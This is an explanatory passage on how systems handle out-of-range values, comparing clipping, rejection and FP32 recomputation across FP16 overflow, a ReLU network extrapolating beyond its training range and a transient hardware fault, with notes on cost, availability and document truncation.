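When a value leaves its range, a system can clip it and continue, reject the input, or recompute the result at higher precision. The next table shows what clipping and recomputing return in three cases. The second row uses the ReLU network trained on $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3, and clipping changes its input to 3. In the third row, the normal range is −5 to 5.

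| Case | Correct value | No action | Clipping | Rerunning in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 300 in FP16 | 90,000 | infinity | 65,504 | 90,000 |
| Input of 30 to the $x^2$ network | 900 | 171 | 9 | 171 |
| Temporary hardware fault in an activation of 0.3 | 0.3 | about 10³⁸ | 5 | 0.3 |

Rerunning the network at higher precision corrects the overflow but not the extrapolation, because the network's arithmetic was already right. For an input of 30, the only way to avoid a wrong answer is to reject the input. Rerunning at any precision also corrects a temporary fault, but a damaged weight would have to be reloaded first.

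Recomputing requests in FP32 adds little computation if it is rare. Even if an FP32 run took ten times as much computation, repeating 0.1% of requests would add 1% to the total. The system should start the second run when values approach the format's limit. If it waits for an infinity in the output, it will miss overflows that turn into ordinary numbers, as in the RMSNorm example.

Rejecting every request that fails a check makes a service less available. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a million requests a day would refuse about 1,000 valid ones. Stopping at every detected fault can also slow training. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, in which memory errors that the hardware could not correct interrupted the job 72 times, or about once every 18 hours.

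Clipping suits systems that must keep running, such as a vehicle's camera system, where an approximate result may be safer than none. But it hides the fact that a value was out of range, so the software should count out-of-range values before replacing them. Cutting a document to the length a language model was trained on is a similar compromise. Every position stays within the trained range, but the model cannot answer questions about the removed text, so the service should tell the user that it shortened the document.
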